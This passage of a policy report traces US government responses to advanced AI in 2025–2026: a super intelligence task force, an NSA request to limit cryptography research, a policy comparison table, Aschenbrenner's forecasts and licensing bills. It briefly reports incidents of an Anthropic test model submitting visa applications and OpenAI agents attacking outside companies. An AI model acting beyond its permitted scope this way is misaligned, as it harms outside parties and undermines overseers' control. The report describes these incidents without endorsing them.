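Trump also signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) the same day, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* accordingly lists super intelligence, digital assets and advanced manufacturing as fields in which Trump has sped up innovation. An official who promises to win the race in super intelligence may now be promising only a healthy software industry.

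Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes his aim "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The force's members include Clayton, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They coordinate policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff, but they do not run a laboratory.

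The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). That purpose makes the task force unlikely to recommend a halt.

The Super Intelligence Force's early work has been about incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, and Michael is to build a system for reporting breaches and other problems. The leaders also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity,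 biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

The government has since put pressure on AI research as well as products. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and let only a small team continue, working with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

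The request resembles the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants and the research limits that Scher and colleagues propose, though it covers only one dangerous subject. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, no matter who produced it. It has passed no equivalent law for AI, and the agency reportedly made a request, not an order.

The following table applies the same four tests to each policy:

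| Policy | Is AGI or superintelligence the goal? | Is there public money? | Does the state control the laboratories? | Is there an alignment programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Yes | Proposed | Through contracts | No |
| Stargate, January 2025 | For OpenAI | No | No | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | For some research | No | Proposed, without a budget |
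| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No | Yes | Only the national laboratories | No |
| Early-access order, June 2026 | No | For cybersecurity | It can delay releases in practice | No |
| Accord and task force, autumn 2026 | In name | Not for building AI | No | Left to the companies |

### Aschenbrenner's political forecasts

By May 2026, Dubach had found no sign of the merger, the trillions of dollars from Congress or the coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner forecast. Only partial substitutes have appeared since then.

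The laboratories remain competitors. They signed the September accord as separate companies and still raise their own money. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that month. Aschenbrenner expected private companies to build the first very large data centres, so Stargate partly fits his forecast, but he thought the later stages would need Congress. Private investors have so far paid for more than he expected, which gives the government less reason to take over.

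Washington has also moved away from one possible basis for a coalition. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule offering 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to American AI chips and limiting sales to most other countries. The Trump administration abandoned it in May. In December it launched Pax Silica, an agreement with countries including Japan and South Korea to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, led the effort. The monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The members cooperate on supply chains, but they do not pool their research on superintelligence or have a veto over how the United States uses it. Britain had both arrangements with the United States for the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement.

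Aschenbrenner's forecast of a sudden political reversal has been somewhat more accurate. In 2026 AI systems learned to hack as well as a nation state, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. The government, which had promised to leave AI alone, began to delay releases and demand incident reports, but it did not take over the laboratories. Aschenbrenner could answer that these shocks were too small, and that he predicted the government project would begin by 2028. If it does begin, officials will already have relationships with the companies and some experience of stopping a release, but no merged workforce, secure facilities or tested alignment programme.

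### Whether Washington has adopted deterrence

There is no public sign that the American government has adopted MAIM. No official has publicly named an intelligence recursion as a red line or threatened to sabotage a Chinese project that crossed it. Any plans to do so would probably be secret, and they could not deter China unless it knew about them.

Washington has adopted some of the measures that accompany MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It restricts exports of advanced chips, though inconsistently, and has agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Action Plan also recommended exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. Someone who had never heard of MAIM could support these policies. The Action Plan's call for military and intelligence data centres that could resist attack by the most capable states fits the strategy less well, because Hendrycks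 and colleagues want the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable.

### Bills for licensing or a halt

Congress has not passed a law to license frontier AI or stop its development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September,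 would go further by outlawing superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, though neither ban would bind Chinese companies.
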